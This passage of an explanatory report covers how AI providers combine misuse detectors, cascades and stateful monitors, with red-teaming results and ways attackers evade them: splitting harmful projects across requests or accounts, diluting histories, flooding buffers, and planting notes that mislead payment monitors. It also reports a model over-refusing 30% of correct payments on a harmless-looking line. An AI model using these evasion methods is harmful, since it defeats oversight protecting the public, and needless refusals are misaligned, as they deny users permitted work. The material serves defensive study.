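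Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Checking the same material again on appeal wouldn't reveal a takeover, so the reviewer needs other evidence, such as login records. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but got the accounts back only after the *New York Times* intervened.

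## Combining detectors: cascades, weighted scores and shared blind spots

Suppose an operator has two detectors. Each catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, and their errors are independent. The operator can act when either detector fires or only when both do.

If one flag is enough, an attack escapes only when both detectors miss it. That happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the detection rate rises to 99%. The false alarm rate rises too, because 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of harmless exchanges set off at least one detector. If both must fire, the detection rate falls to 0.9² = 81% and the false alarm rate to 0.01² = 0.01%. On a service with 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are attacks, the rules compare as follows:

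| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | 1% | 900 | 1,000,000 |
| Either detector fires | 99% | 1.99% | 990 | 1,990,000 |
| Both detectors fire | 81% | 0.01% | 810 | 10,000 |

The strict rule misses 180 attacks that the loose one catches, but it avoids nearly two million false alarms. An operator can use both rules by checking an input more closely after one flag and refusing it after two.

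If any detector in a mesh can block an exchange, each new detector can add false alarms, so the operator needs to limit the false alarm rate of the whole mesh. A company that adds a detector for each new kind of misuse may end up with twenty, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of harmless exchanges, a rate few operators would choose. To keep the total at 0.1%, the operator would have to hold each detector to about 0.005%, and each would then miss more attacks.

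### Adding up the evidence

Both rules waste information, because they reduce each score to a yes or a no before combining them. Take two independent copies of the invented detector from the discussion of thresholds, whose scores centre on 0 for harmless exchanges and on 4 for attacks. With the thresholds reset so that every arrangement has the same false alarm rate of 0.135%, the detection rates are:

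| Arrangement | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| One detector | 84.1% |
| Either score above 3.2 | 95.4% |
| Both scores above 1.8 | 97.3% |
| Sum of the scores above 4.2 | 99.6% |

An attack that scores 2.2 on both detectors gets past the "either" rule, and one that scores 4.5 and 0.5 gets past the "both" rule. A rule that adds the scores catches both attacks, because a strong score on one detector can make up for a weak score on the other.

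Adding works here because the likelihood ratios of independent detectors multiply, so their logarithms add:

log Λ(x₁, …, xₙ) = log Λ₁(x₁) + … + log Λₙ(xₙ)

By the Neyman–Pearson result, a threshold on this sum is the best possible rule.

Engineers who built networks of sensors often couldn't send full measurements to a common centre, only each sensor's decision. In 1981 Robert Tenney and Nils Sandell worked out how the separate sensors should decide. Each should still compare its own likelihood ratio with a threshold, but the best threshold for one sensor depends on the thresholds of the others, so an engineer has to set them together. In 1986 Z. Chair and Pramod Varshney gave the best rule for the centre that receives the decisions. If detector *i* has detection rate dᵢ and false alarm rate fᵢ, the centre adds

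- log(dᵢ / fᵢ) if the detector fired
- log((1 − dᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)) if it did not

and compares the total with a threshold.

For the two detectors at the start of this section, a flag multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, and the absence of a flag multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.99, or about 0.1. One flag out of two gives a ratio of about 9, and two flags give 8,100. With the invented numbers used earlier for the three responses, a second check needed a ratio of 0.1, a refusal 10 and a ban 10,000. So one flag is easily enough for a second check but just short of a refusal, and two flags justify a refusal but not a ban.

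The weights also differ between detectors. If a strict detector catches 60% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a flag from it multiplies the ratio by 600, while no flag divides it by only 2.5. For a more sensitive detector that catches 95% of attacks but flags 10% of harmless exchanges, a flag multiplies the ratio by 9.5, while no flag divides it by 18. A simple majority vote would count the two detectors' flags equally.

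This assumes that the detectors err independently, both on attacks and on harmless traffic. If the second detector is a copy of the first, two flags provide no more evidence than one. The true ratio is then 90, and the formula overstates it by a factor of 90.

### Anthropic's cascade

Running every detector on every exchange is expensive. A cascade saves money by having a cheap detector screen everything and pass only suspicious items to a more expensive one. The first detector's threshold can be low, because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computing but doesn't interrupt the user.

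Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades at Anthropic. The first used two language models as classifiers, the smaller at about a third of the cost of the larger. They set the smaller one's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Compared with running the larger classifier on everything, the cost was

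1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The screening stage accounted for about 77% of that total, so it was the obvious part to replace. (Compared with the older exchange classifier, the saving was 5.4-fold, but a threefold saving came from the newer large classifier and related engineering.)

In the second cascade, which Anthropic calls its production-grade system, a linear probe screens traffic using almost no compute. It escalated about 5.5% of live traffic in a month-long shadow run, so the cascade's compute use fell to about 0.055 on the same scale, an eighth of the first cascade's.

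The system then combines the two detectors' logits, or raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, a probability of about 44%. If the classifier had given it 1, the final score would have been 1.55, or about 82%. Many cascades discard the first detector's score once the second has run, but Anthropic's keeps it, so a high probe score can outweigh a slightly negative classifier score.

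A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so this formula is close to the optimal sum. Scaling the weights to add up to one makes no difference, because the threshold can be scaled to match. In theory, two independent and well-calibrated detectors should have equal weights, and Cunningham and colleagues found equal weights nearly the best in offline tests. Those tests used the same attacks to choose the weights and to measure the result, which overstates the combination's performance, though probably not by much if equal weights do almost as well.

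The final score led to refusal for 0.05% of queries. Out of 100 million queries, the probe would send 5.5 million to the classifier, and 50,000 would be refused. Refusing every query the probe flagged would block 110 times as many.

The weak point of any cascade is its first stage, because an attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the classifier. If the probe escalates 98% of attacks and the second stage flags 95% of those, the system catches 93%, and improving the classifier cannot raise that above 98%. Anthropic's low escalation threshold provides a good margin on known attacks, but less assurance against attacks designed to keep the probe's score low.

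### What the red-teaming showed

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack four successive systems, with top bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. Testers had to find a single method that would get the protected model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions and a grading rubric rated each of those answers at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

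| System | Relative cost | Live queries refused | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10–32) |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1–32) |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (3–21) |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1–28) |

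The intervals are standard for counts of rare events. The oldest system is a newer build of the first Constitutional Classifiers, so its refusal rate is well below the original build's 0.38%.

The final system clearly uses much less compute. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker, because it rests on one vulnerability, and the uncertainty interval for its vulnerability rate covers most of the oldest system's interval. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they found one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this favourable to the final system would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

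There is better evidence that the three newer systems as a group improved on the oldest. They had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in twenty. All three read the prompt and the reply together, so that change probably explains much of the improvement. The data can't show how the three rank against each other.

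Even these calculations are generous, because they treat attempts as independent when one tester may send thousands of variations on one idea. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test for the two cascades. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading rubrics, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on every question. Those changes probably made the testers more effective, so the newer systems may be better than the raw rates suggest. But the systems protected different Claude models, which could account for some of the difference.

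A stricter measure counts only attacks that answered all eight questions at the required level. Testers found four against the oldest system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against either cascade, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts on the final system. But experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the bounty had made that system look stronger than it was. Cunningham and colleagues thank British and American government institutes and the safety organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions, but they report no comparable expert result for the final system. The finding of no universal jailbreaks in that system therefore comes from bounty testing, which had missed them in the earlier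 cascade.

### Tiers at Google and OpenAI

Google's cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks uses two thresholds on the probe's score where Anthropic's uses one. Kramár and colleagues define it as follows:

- at or below the lower threshold, the system allows the prompt
- between the thresholds, a language model decides
- at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt without asking the model

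In their tests, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error margins were wide. A cheaper version of the cascade still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that Flash judged only around 2% of the prompts. The cascade can beat Flash, its stronger member, because Flash makes some mistakes on prompts where the probe is confidently right, and the cascade doesn't send those prompts to Flash.

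The upper threshold saves little money when attacks are rare, since few prompts score that high. Its main effect in Google's design is to prevent the language model from overriding the probe's confident flags. A persuasive prompt therefore can't escape such a flag by fooling the language model, but the model also can't correct a confident false alarm. Anthropic's weighted score allows some correction in both directions.

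These results come from an experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google's newest model is Gemini 4 Argon. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini Analysis (Defender's View)*, a vendor's blog post, says that Argon adds real-time screening for cyber and biological misuse that uses the conversation's context. It is unclear from this description whether the screening is a cascade.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes a first tier that determines only whether content concerns biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then judges the biological content. Detecting a topic is easier than detecting harm, since the filter doesn't have to tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker. However, the second tier has more to check when the topic is popular, and a request whose subject is disguised may never reach it. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak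 attempts directly, which is harder but sends fewer legitimate biology requests to the second stage.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all tool use by the publicly deployed GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative. OpenAI says this has a "significant compute cost". A cascade would use less compute, but its first stage would have to recognise harmful actions using little compute, and an agent's harmful step can closely resemble an ordinary one.

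The model's own training to refuse is another layer, and testers need to measure it separately, as OpenAI does in its jailbreak tests on Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that a test of the whole system can miss weaknesses in this layer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received several versions of the model before its release in November 2026. One early version, with the system-level biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Versions with the full production safeguards refused them throughout.

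The classifiers had made up for a gap in the model's training, as a second layer should. But anyone who tested only the complete system would have seen it refuse every request and concluded that both layers worked, when the service relied on the classifiers alone. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version whose model refused every test request without help from the classifiers.

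### When detectors miss the same attacks

Timm and colleagues compare layered safeguards to an aircraft that can land after one engine fails. The comparison holds only if the engines fail for different reasons, since contaminated fuel from a shared tank can stop both.

The two detectors in the earlier example each catch 90% of attacks. If half of the attacks one misses also get past the other, flagging when either fires catches 95% of attacks, so five times as many escape as under independence. If half of their false alarms also coincide, requiring both to fire gives a false alarm rate of 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% in the first table. Two flags together then give a likelihood ratio of 170, compared with 8,100 under independence. An operator who relied on the higher figure would refuse or ban people on far weaker evidence than that figure implied.

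The value of adding a detector therefore depends on how its errors overlap with those of the detectors already in place. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on the recorded jailbreaks they had used to test the probe. They ranked the exchanges by each detector's score and compared the rankings. The rankings from two language-model classifiers of different sizes agreed more closely than those from the probe and the larger classifier. Combining the two classifiers worked only modestly better than using one. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked much better than either alone, and took less compute than the pair of classifiers.

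The probe was trained on the same collection of examples as the classifiers, so different training data can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the probe uses the protected model's internal state, while both classifiers process only the text. A disguise that makes a reply look innocent to the classifiers must still let the protected model interpret the user's request, and traces of that interpretation may remain in its activations.

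The measurement covers attacks that predate the probe. Someone attacking the combined system would search for prompts that fool both detectors. Low correlation on old attacks makes such prompts harder to find but doesn't prove that they are scarce.

Detectors can also fail together because of the software around them. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the infrastructure could act as effective jailbreaks. If the routing code skips an exchange, every detector behind it misses the exchange, however different their designs. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the whole path from the user's prompt to the refusal, in each environment where the system runs.

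### Counting sources instead of votes

In an October 2026 study of payment approvals, Zanolini directly measured which monitors fail together. The study used twelve small monitors, made by running each of four language models from different companies separately on the invoice, the vendor record and the supplier's portal. All twelve also read the paying agent's justification. Zanolini fixed the main hypotheses before testing them on 6,560 new items.

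Some monitors wrongly approved frauds and others wrongly blocked correct payments, and the groups that failed together differed between the two kinds of error. Frauds got through when the attacker corrupted a source, which affected only the monitors that read that source. In 99.9% of 3,120 fraud attempts, all the monitors that wrongly approved shared one source. Notes planted in the justification rarely got a fraud approved, but they caused refusals among monitors of all three sources.

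Monitors that shared a source tended to fail together (rank correlation of about 0.70), while sharing a base model predicted almost nothing (0.01). A buyer who picks models from four companies but gives them all the same document therefore gains much less diversity than it seems.

This pattern makes it hard to choose how many approvals a payment should need. A forged invoice can get all four monitors that read it to approve, so stopping the fraud requires a threshold of at least five. But the strongest blocking notes made eight to ten of the twelve monitors reject a correct payment, leaving only two to four approvals, so any threshold that stops the fraud would also block that payment.

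Zanolini's alternative is to approve a payment when the monitors in favour have read at least two different sources. The rules blocked these shares of correct payments, counting payments under attack as well as untouched ones:

| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number of approvals | 33.2% |
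| Majority | 57.1% |

The first two rules approved equally few frauds, about 0.1%. The weighted vote is closely related to Chair and Varshney's rule and would be the best choice if the monitors failed independently. It performed worse than an unweighted rule that accounted for how the failures were connected.

The two-source rule also has a breaking point. Let A be a set of monitors that some attack can fool into approving a fraud, R a set that some attack can fool into blocking a correct payment, and M the set of all monitors. A rule that withstands every such attack exists only if

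A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and every R

Otherwise, a forgery could fool the same monitors that still approve a correct payment after a blocking attack, and the operator can't tell the forgery from the correct payment. Zanolini had predicted that the twelve monitors would meet this condition, but they didn't, because the note left only two invoice readers approving the correct payment. Zanolini reports the worst-case test as a negative result. After the rule engine was added, the monitors met the condition for all the measured attacks, and the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

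Stronger models reduce the need for a clever rule. The planted notes didn't mislead Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and with these models as monitors, several ways of requiring two sources worked equally well. However, Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice email ended with a line that looked like a trace of tampering but gave no instruction. If every monitor must approve, an attacker could use such a line to hold up payments. Under the two-source rule, the other records can outweigh the suspicious one.

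The percentages come from one invented payment task, and an attacker who corrupts two sources still succeeds. Two records that draw on the same upstream data count as one source. When one source is corrupted, a single stray error can let a fraud through. Requiring a second approver from outside any one source removed those errors in the tests, but raised the share of correct payments blocked to 13.2%.

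Conversations are harder to protect this way than payments. A prompt classifier, an exchange classifier and a probe process a conversation differently, but all three depend on a prompt the attacker writes, so by Zanolini's standard they share a source. Some safeguards don't depend on judging text. For example, sandboxes, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alongside monitoring, limit what a model can reach. For detection, the nearest equivalents of the vendor record are the written scope of an authorised security test, an account's login records and its past requests.

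## Accumulating evidence over one account's history

Suppose one account asks a chatbot for a copy of a company's login page, then for a password-reset email to an employee, and a week later for help with a link in the email. Web developers ask for all of these things, but together the results make a phishing kit, which tricks people into typing their passwords into a fake page. A detector can reasonably allow each request, because most people who send one like it are honest. Only a stateful monitor, a detector that keeps a record of earlier requests, can use the combination as evidence.

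Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem formally for a conversation. Let g be any risk score for a single turn (a message and its reply), with threshold τ, and let G be a score that also uses the earlier turns, with threshold θ. Risk has accumulated when the conversation as a whole breaks the rules and

max g(tᵢ) < τ, but max G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ

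The account's history raises a flag even though no single turn does. Each part of the project is an ordinary request, so Hu and Wang's limit on monitors that judge one message at a time applies here too, and a better classifier wouldn't remove that limit.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested how much attackers gain by splitting a harmful project into parts. They tried two projects on nine models and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole project was in one prompt, 26% when the parts followed each other in one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Splitting made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a login page or a phishing email. If GPT-5.6 Sol did this by refusing the individual parts, it would also refuse honest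 web developers who make the same requests.

The gain can be larger when a model refuses firmly. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, June 2025, since revised) used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that models with safeguards refuse to answer and weak models can't. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly and 18.7% under the best of four jailbreak methods. When a weak model split each question into harmless-looking ones and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 45.3% right, though some of its correct answers were presumably guesses.

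The pieces were also hard to detect one at a time. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, on examples of the attacks it would face. Its AUC (another name for AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5) was 0.89 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.76 on the pieces.

### Runs of similar queries

Researchers first tried judging sequences of queries in work on image classifiers. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. If the classifier runs on someone else's server, finding the right alteration can take thousands of queries with nearly identical pictures.

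Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for such runs. It stores each account's recent queries in a compressed form that puts similar pictures close together, and flags a new query if its average distance to the 50 nearest stored ones is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would be flagged, and assumed that the attacker would lose an account with each flag. One standard attack needed about 14,700 queries and raised 288 flags, and another needed about 325,000 and raised 6,377. Later tests were less favourable. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the detector caught only a small share of an attack's queries, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes false alarms on harmless queries that look alike and attacks that adapt to keep their distances above the threshold.

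A project split into parts doesn't produce a series of similar requests, because a request for a login page and a request for an email have little in common. A monitor for language models therefore needs to combine requests by how suspicious they are rather than how similar.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a method for deciding between two explanations as the evidence comes in, with factory inspection as an early use. Applied to an account, it gives each request xᵢ a log-likelihood ratio and adds them up:

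zᵢ = log[ p(xᵢ | attacker) / p(xᵢ | honest user) ]

Sₙ = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ

The operator chooses α, the share of honest accounts that the test may flag, and β, the share of attackers that it may miss. The test then stops at one of two bounds, which Wald showed are approximately

- flag the account when Sₙ ≥ log[(1 − β) / α]
- clear the account when Sₙ ≤ log[β / (1 − α)]

If the test may flag 0.1% of honest accounts and miss 10% of attackers, the upper bound is log(0.9 / 0.001) = log 900, or about 6.8. A request that is three times as likely from an attacker as from an honest user adds log 3, or about 1.1. Six such requests bring the sum to about 6.6, and a seventh takes it past the bound. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

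The test shows why it is right to allow each request. If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, a single request with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the chance that the account is an attacker's to only 3 in 100,000. Seven such requests raise it to about 2%, which justifies a closer check but not a ban.

Adding the logarithms assumes that, for a given kind of user, each request is independent of the others. That assumption is badly wrong for honest specialists. A toxicologist's job explains all seven of their questions about poisons, so the questions are much weaker evidence than seven independent requests would be. Suppose that one honest account in 200 belongs to a specialist whose requests look just like an attacker's. Any history is then at least 1/200 as likely from an honest account as from an attacker, so the true likelihood ratio can never exceed 200, however long the history.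 The summed logarithms would still give a ratio above 900, and the test would flag the specialists. The operator needs evidence from outside the requests, such as a verified employer, to tell specialists from attackers.

### Dilution

Most of an attacker's requests may be ordinary, and ordinary requests count as evidence of honesty. If each is 0.9 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user, it adds log 0.9, or about −0.1, to the account's running total. Wald's lower bound in the example is about −2.3, so 22 ordinary requests would clear an account permanently. Permanent clearance makes sense for a crate of machine parts, but an account's owner can become an attacker later or sell the account to one.

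Without the lower bound, the account can still build up credit. After 200 ordinary requests the sum is about −21, and it then takes 26 suspicious requests to reach the upper bound instead of seven. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a rule that prevents this, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ)

The sum never falls below zero, so a long clean record earns no credit. The rule in effect tries every possible starting point for the attack and keeps the one with the most evidence since then. In the invented example, the two sums compare as follows:

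| What the account sends | Suspicious requests before the plain sum flags it | Suspicious requests before CUSUM flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious requests only | 7 | 7 |
| 200 ordinary requests, then suspicious ones | 26 | 7 |
| Five ordinary requests after each suspicious one | 11 | 11 |
| Ten ordinary requests after each suspicious one | 128 | 128 |
| Eleven ordinary requests after each suspicious one | Never | Never |

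CUSUM prevents ordinary requests made before an attack from offsetting later suspicious ones, but ordinary requests mixed in during the attack still lower the sum. With eleven ordinary requests for each suspicious one, the sum falls back to zero before the next suspicious request. An operator could count ordinary requests as neutral, but then an honest user's occasional odd requests would stay in the sum permanently.

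Because CUSUM never stops testing, it will eventually flag any honest account that stays long enough. False alarms are therefore usually measured by the average number of requests between them, which is at least eʰ for a bound of h if the likelihood ratios are right. A bound of 6.8 guarantees an average of only about 900 requests, a few months' use for a busy customer. To guarantee a million, the operator would have to raise the bound to 13.8, which takes 13 suspicious requests to reach.

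Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply CUSUM within single conversations. A small network reads the activations of the open model Qwen2.5-7B and gives each turn a risk score rₜ. The system turns the score into log-odds, subtracts κ, the average for harmless conversations, and updates the sum:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + logit(rₜ) − κ)

If the sum is high but below the bound, the system simulates a few more turns and raises an early flag if the conversation looks easy to steer toward harm. On a large collection of attacks that averaged five turns, it flagged 88.7% of the attacks and 7.9% of harmless conversations on the same topics. Without CUSUM, it flagged 93.8% of the attacks and 13.8% of the harmless conversations, and its flags came 1.5 turns before the model complied, rather than 1.1. Waiting for evidence to build up therefore avoided many false alarms, but the system flagged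 attacks later and missed more of them. A stricter threshold on single turns might have had some of the same effect.

For a whole account, κ would need to be slightly above the harmless average. If κ equals the average, an honest user's sum has no tendency to fall, and because the sum can't go below zero, chance variation gradually pushes it up. This hardly matters over five turns, but it would cause false alarms over thousands of requests. The higher κ fixes this, though it also makes dilution easier.

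### Keeping the most suspicious requests

A sum is a single number, so it can't show how the requests fit together. Another option is to give a language model the account's history and ask whether the requests, taken together, are part of a harmful project. A long history won't fit in a small model's context, so the monitor has to select parts of it.

Brown and colleagues first tried a rolling window, which holds the most recent requests. It worked when about half of an attacker's requests belonged to the project. When the attacker mixed in many ordinary requests, the relevant ones dropped out of the window before enough of them accumulated.

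Their alternative is a buffer that keeps the most suspicious requests, however old they are. The fine-tuned Llama Guard scores each request by itself, and the buffer holds the 30 highest-scoring ones from a history of 10 to 400 requests (or all of them, if there are fewer than 30). A model then reads the buffer, from most to least suspicious, and judges the account. When Llama Guard read the buffer, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 compared with judging requests separately. With the larger Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model gained more, probably because finding a project in 30 requests takes more reasoning than scoring one.

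Dilution still raised the number of false alarms for every classifier that Brown and colleagues tried. Part of the reason may be how the buffer selects requests. If 5% of an honest biologist's requests look alarming, a history of 30 contains one or two of them, but a history of 400 contains about 20, and the buffer collects them all, so it looks more suspicious the longer the biologist uses the service. A threshold that depends on the length of the history would help, but it would miss more attackers with long histories.

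When the buffer caught 90% of harmful accounts, 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. (The study mislabels the share of wrong flags, 81% to 87%, as the false positive rate.) Precision stayed in that range whether one in ten of an attacker's requests was harmful or one in 4,000. This is weak evidence that the buffer withstands dilution, because precision was about the same at a 99% detection rate, and a monitor that flagged almost every account would produce the same pattern. The honest accounts in the test were also harder to clear than most real customers would be, because they sent questions derived from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

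### Keeping an inventory

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) also proposes a limited memory that keeps the most informative fragments from different sessions. Isak and Dressman object that nobody can know in advance which fragments matter. A login page becomes evidence of phishing only when the email that goes with it appears, and by then the memory may have discarded the page.

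Their system, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each account. Experts first break each kind of attack into the parts it requires, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and marks which parts they contain, giving a list vⱼ of ones and zeros. The account's inventory V combines the lists with a logical OR, so that a part counts as present if any session produced it:

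V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Magnet flags the account when the inventory contains a large enough share of the parts for any one attack. Ordinary sessions can't dilute the inventory, because they remove nothing from it. Repeating a request doesn't add to it. Magnet ignores the user's explanations, so a false claim to be a student doesn't affect the result.

Isak and Dressman compared three monitors, all built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 336 scenarios:

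| What the monitor judges | Attacks flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| The inventory | 75.0% | About 95% |

Almost all of the gain came from looking across sessions at all. If about half the scenarios were attacks, the inventory caught only five more attacks than the buffer, a difference that could easily be chance.

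The inventory did better than the buffer in a test of flooding, in which an attacker fills the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the buffer caught 43% of attacks, down from 59%, while the inventory caught 66%, down from 73%. Copies shouldn't change an inventory, so the variation in its results, from 62% to 73%, is measurement noise. The buffer's results also rose and fell before dropping sharply at 20 copies, when copies of a single message could fill all of its places.

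Adding harmless sessions had little effect on any of the three monitors, which seems to contradict Brown and colleagues. This is probably because Isak and Dressman drew much of their harmless material from a public collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations, which look nothing like phishing, so the monitors could easily ignore them. Dilution is a greater problem when the harmless requests come from the same field as the harmful ones.

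Magnet can detect only projects that experts have already broken down into parts, and an attacker who uses several accounts leaves each inventory incomplete. Because inventory entries never expire, a web developer who keeps an account for years will probably collect a login form, an email template and hosting instructions for unrelated customers. An operator could let old entries expire, but a patient attacker could then wait between requests until earlier entries are gone. The inventory also can't distinguish a phisher from a company that sends fake phishing emails to train its staff, so a flag should lead to a check on what connects the parts.

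### Lightweight monitors of long conversations

The same problems arise within one long conversation, where running a large model over the full text after every message takes a lot of compute. The monitors that need the least compute combine scores that other detectors have already given to each turn. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that a weighted average is a poor way to do this because it gives twenty suspicious turns in a row the same score as one. Corll's formula, which needs no language model, instead combines the highest single score, the share of turns that look suspicious and the number of different kinds of suspicious pattern. It flagged 90.8% of 588 attacks and 1.2% of about 10,000 harmless conversations, though the two groups came from different public collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

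A small model can learn which turns of a conversation matter. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the security company Zscaler. A language encoder with 278 million parameters processes each turn separately, then a second network compares the results and goes back to particular words where necessary. For 24 turns of 256 tokens, processing the turns separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, token comparisons per layer, whereas comparing every token with every other would take 6,144², or about 38 million.

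On 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. The small model had the advantage of training on nearly 100,000 labelled conversations, many with the same kinds of attack as the test. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second network with a plain average of the turns, the detection rate fell to 75.6% and the false alarm rate rose to 4.6%. The detector keeps only the latest 24 turns, so in longer conversations it loses earlier evidence, as a rolling window does.

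Tests of such monitors can be misleading when conversation length reveals which conversations are attacks. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a public collection of conversations, every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect AUC of 1. They therefore built a dataset in which every conversation has eight user messages, and trained a small network on it to track changes of subject, the build-up of sensitive details and the model's growing willingness to comply.

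They then tested the network on attacks written by people and harmless chats of the same length. It scored an AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.695 for Llama Guard 3. But Qwen3Guard, which read the whole transcript and wasn't trained on their data, scored 0.997. For three-message conversations, reading everything is practical and seems to work better than tracking a few signals. An account's history over several months is too long to read in full, so the operator still has to decide what to keep.

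## Finding one attack spread over many accounts

An attacker can open more accounts to get past any monitor that keeps one record per account. If the login page, the email and the link for a phishing kit are each requested from a different account, no single account's history contains the whole kit. Sometimes the operator can connect the accounts through something harder to replace than a username. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses, but they haven't tested any of these, and their inventory assumes that the attacker stays on one account. If the attacker changes all of these identifiers, the operator has little evidence to link the accounts except the content of the requests.

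Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that works from the content. It searches all users' requests for ones that seem to belong to the same project, and a language model then judges them together. (Davis Brown also led the earlier study of the 30-request buffer, but this is a different system.)

### How well splitting hides an attack

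Brown and colleagues first built an attacking system so that they would have something to detect. A supervising model splits a hacking exercise into parts and gives each one to a separate helper agent, disguised as ordinary engineering work. Each helper represents one account and has no information about the others. The supervisor, the open model gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten hard exercises on its own, but it solved 37% when GPT-5.2 agents did the disguised parts.

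The standard monitor in these tests was GPT-4.1 mini, which judged one agent's session at a time. It caught nearly every attack within a single session, even when the attacker had split the task into steps, but only about 20% of attacks spread over several sessions. The spread attacks could also carry out more than twice as many actions before the first flag. In the study's main experiment, the same model caught between 55% and 85% of spread attacks, depending on its threshold and the amount of benign traffic, so the 20% figure depends heavily on the set-up.

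### Clustering requests as they arrive

The new monitor builds on the standard one. It handles each request in six steps:

1. The standard monitor gives the request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar vectors.
3. The system compares the vector with the centre of every existing cluster. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre moves slightly towards it. If not, the request starts a new cluster.
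4. The cluster stores the text and its score, leaving out exact duplicates.
5. The system adds up the highest suspicion scores in the cluster.
6. If the sum passes a bound, or if the new request looks suspicious by itself, a language model reads the request beside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it. Otherwise the request goes ahead.

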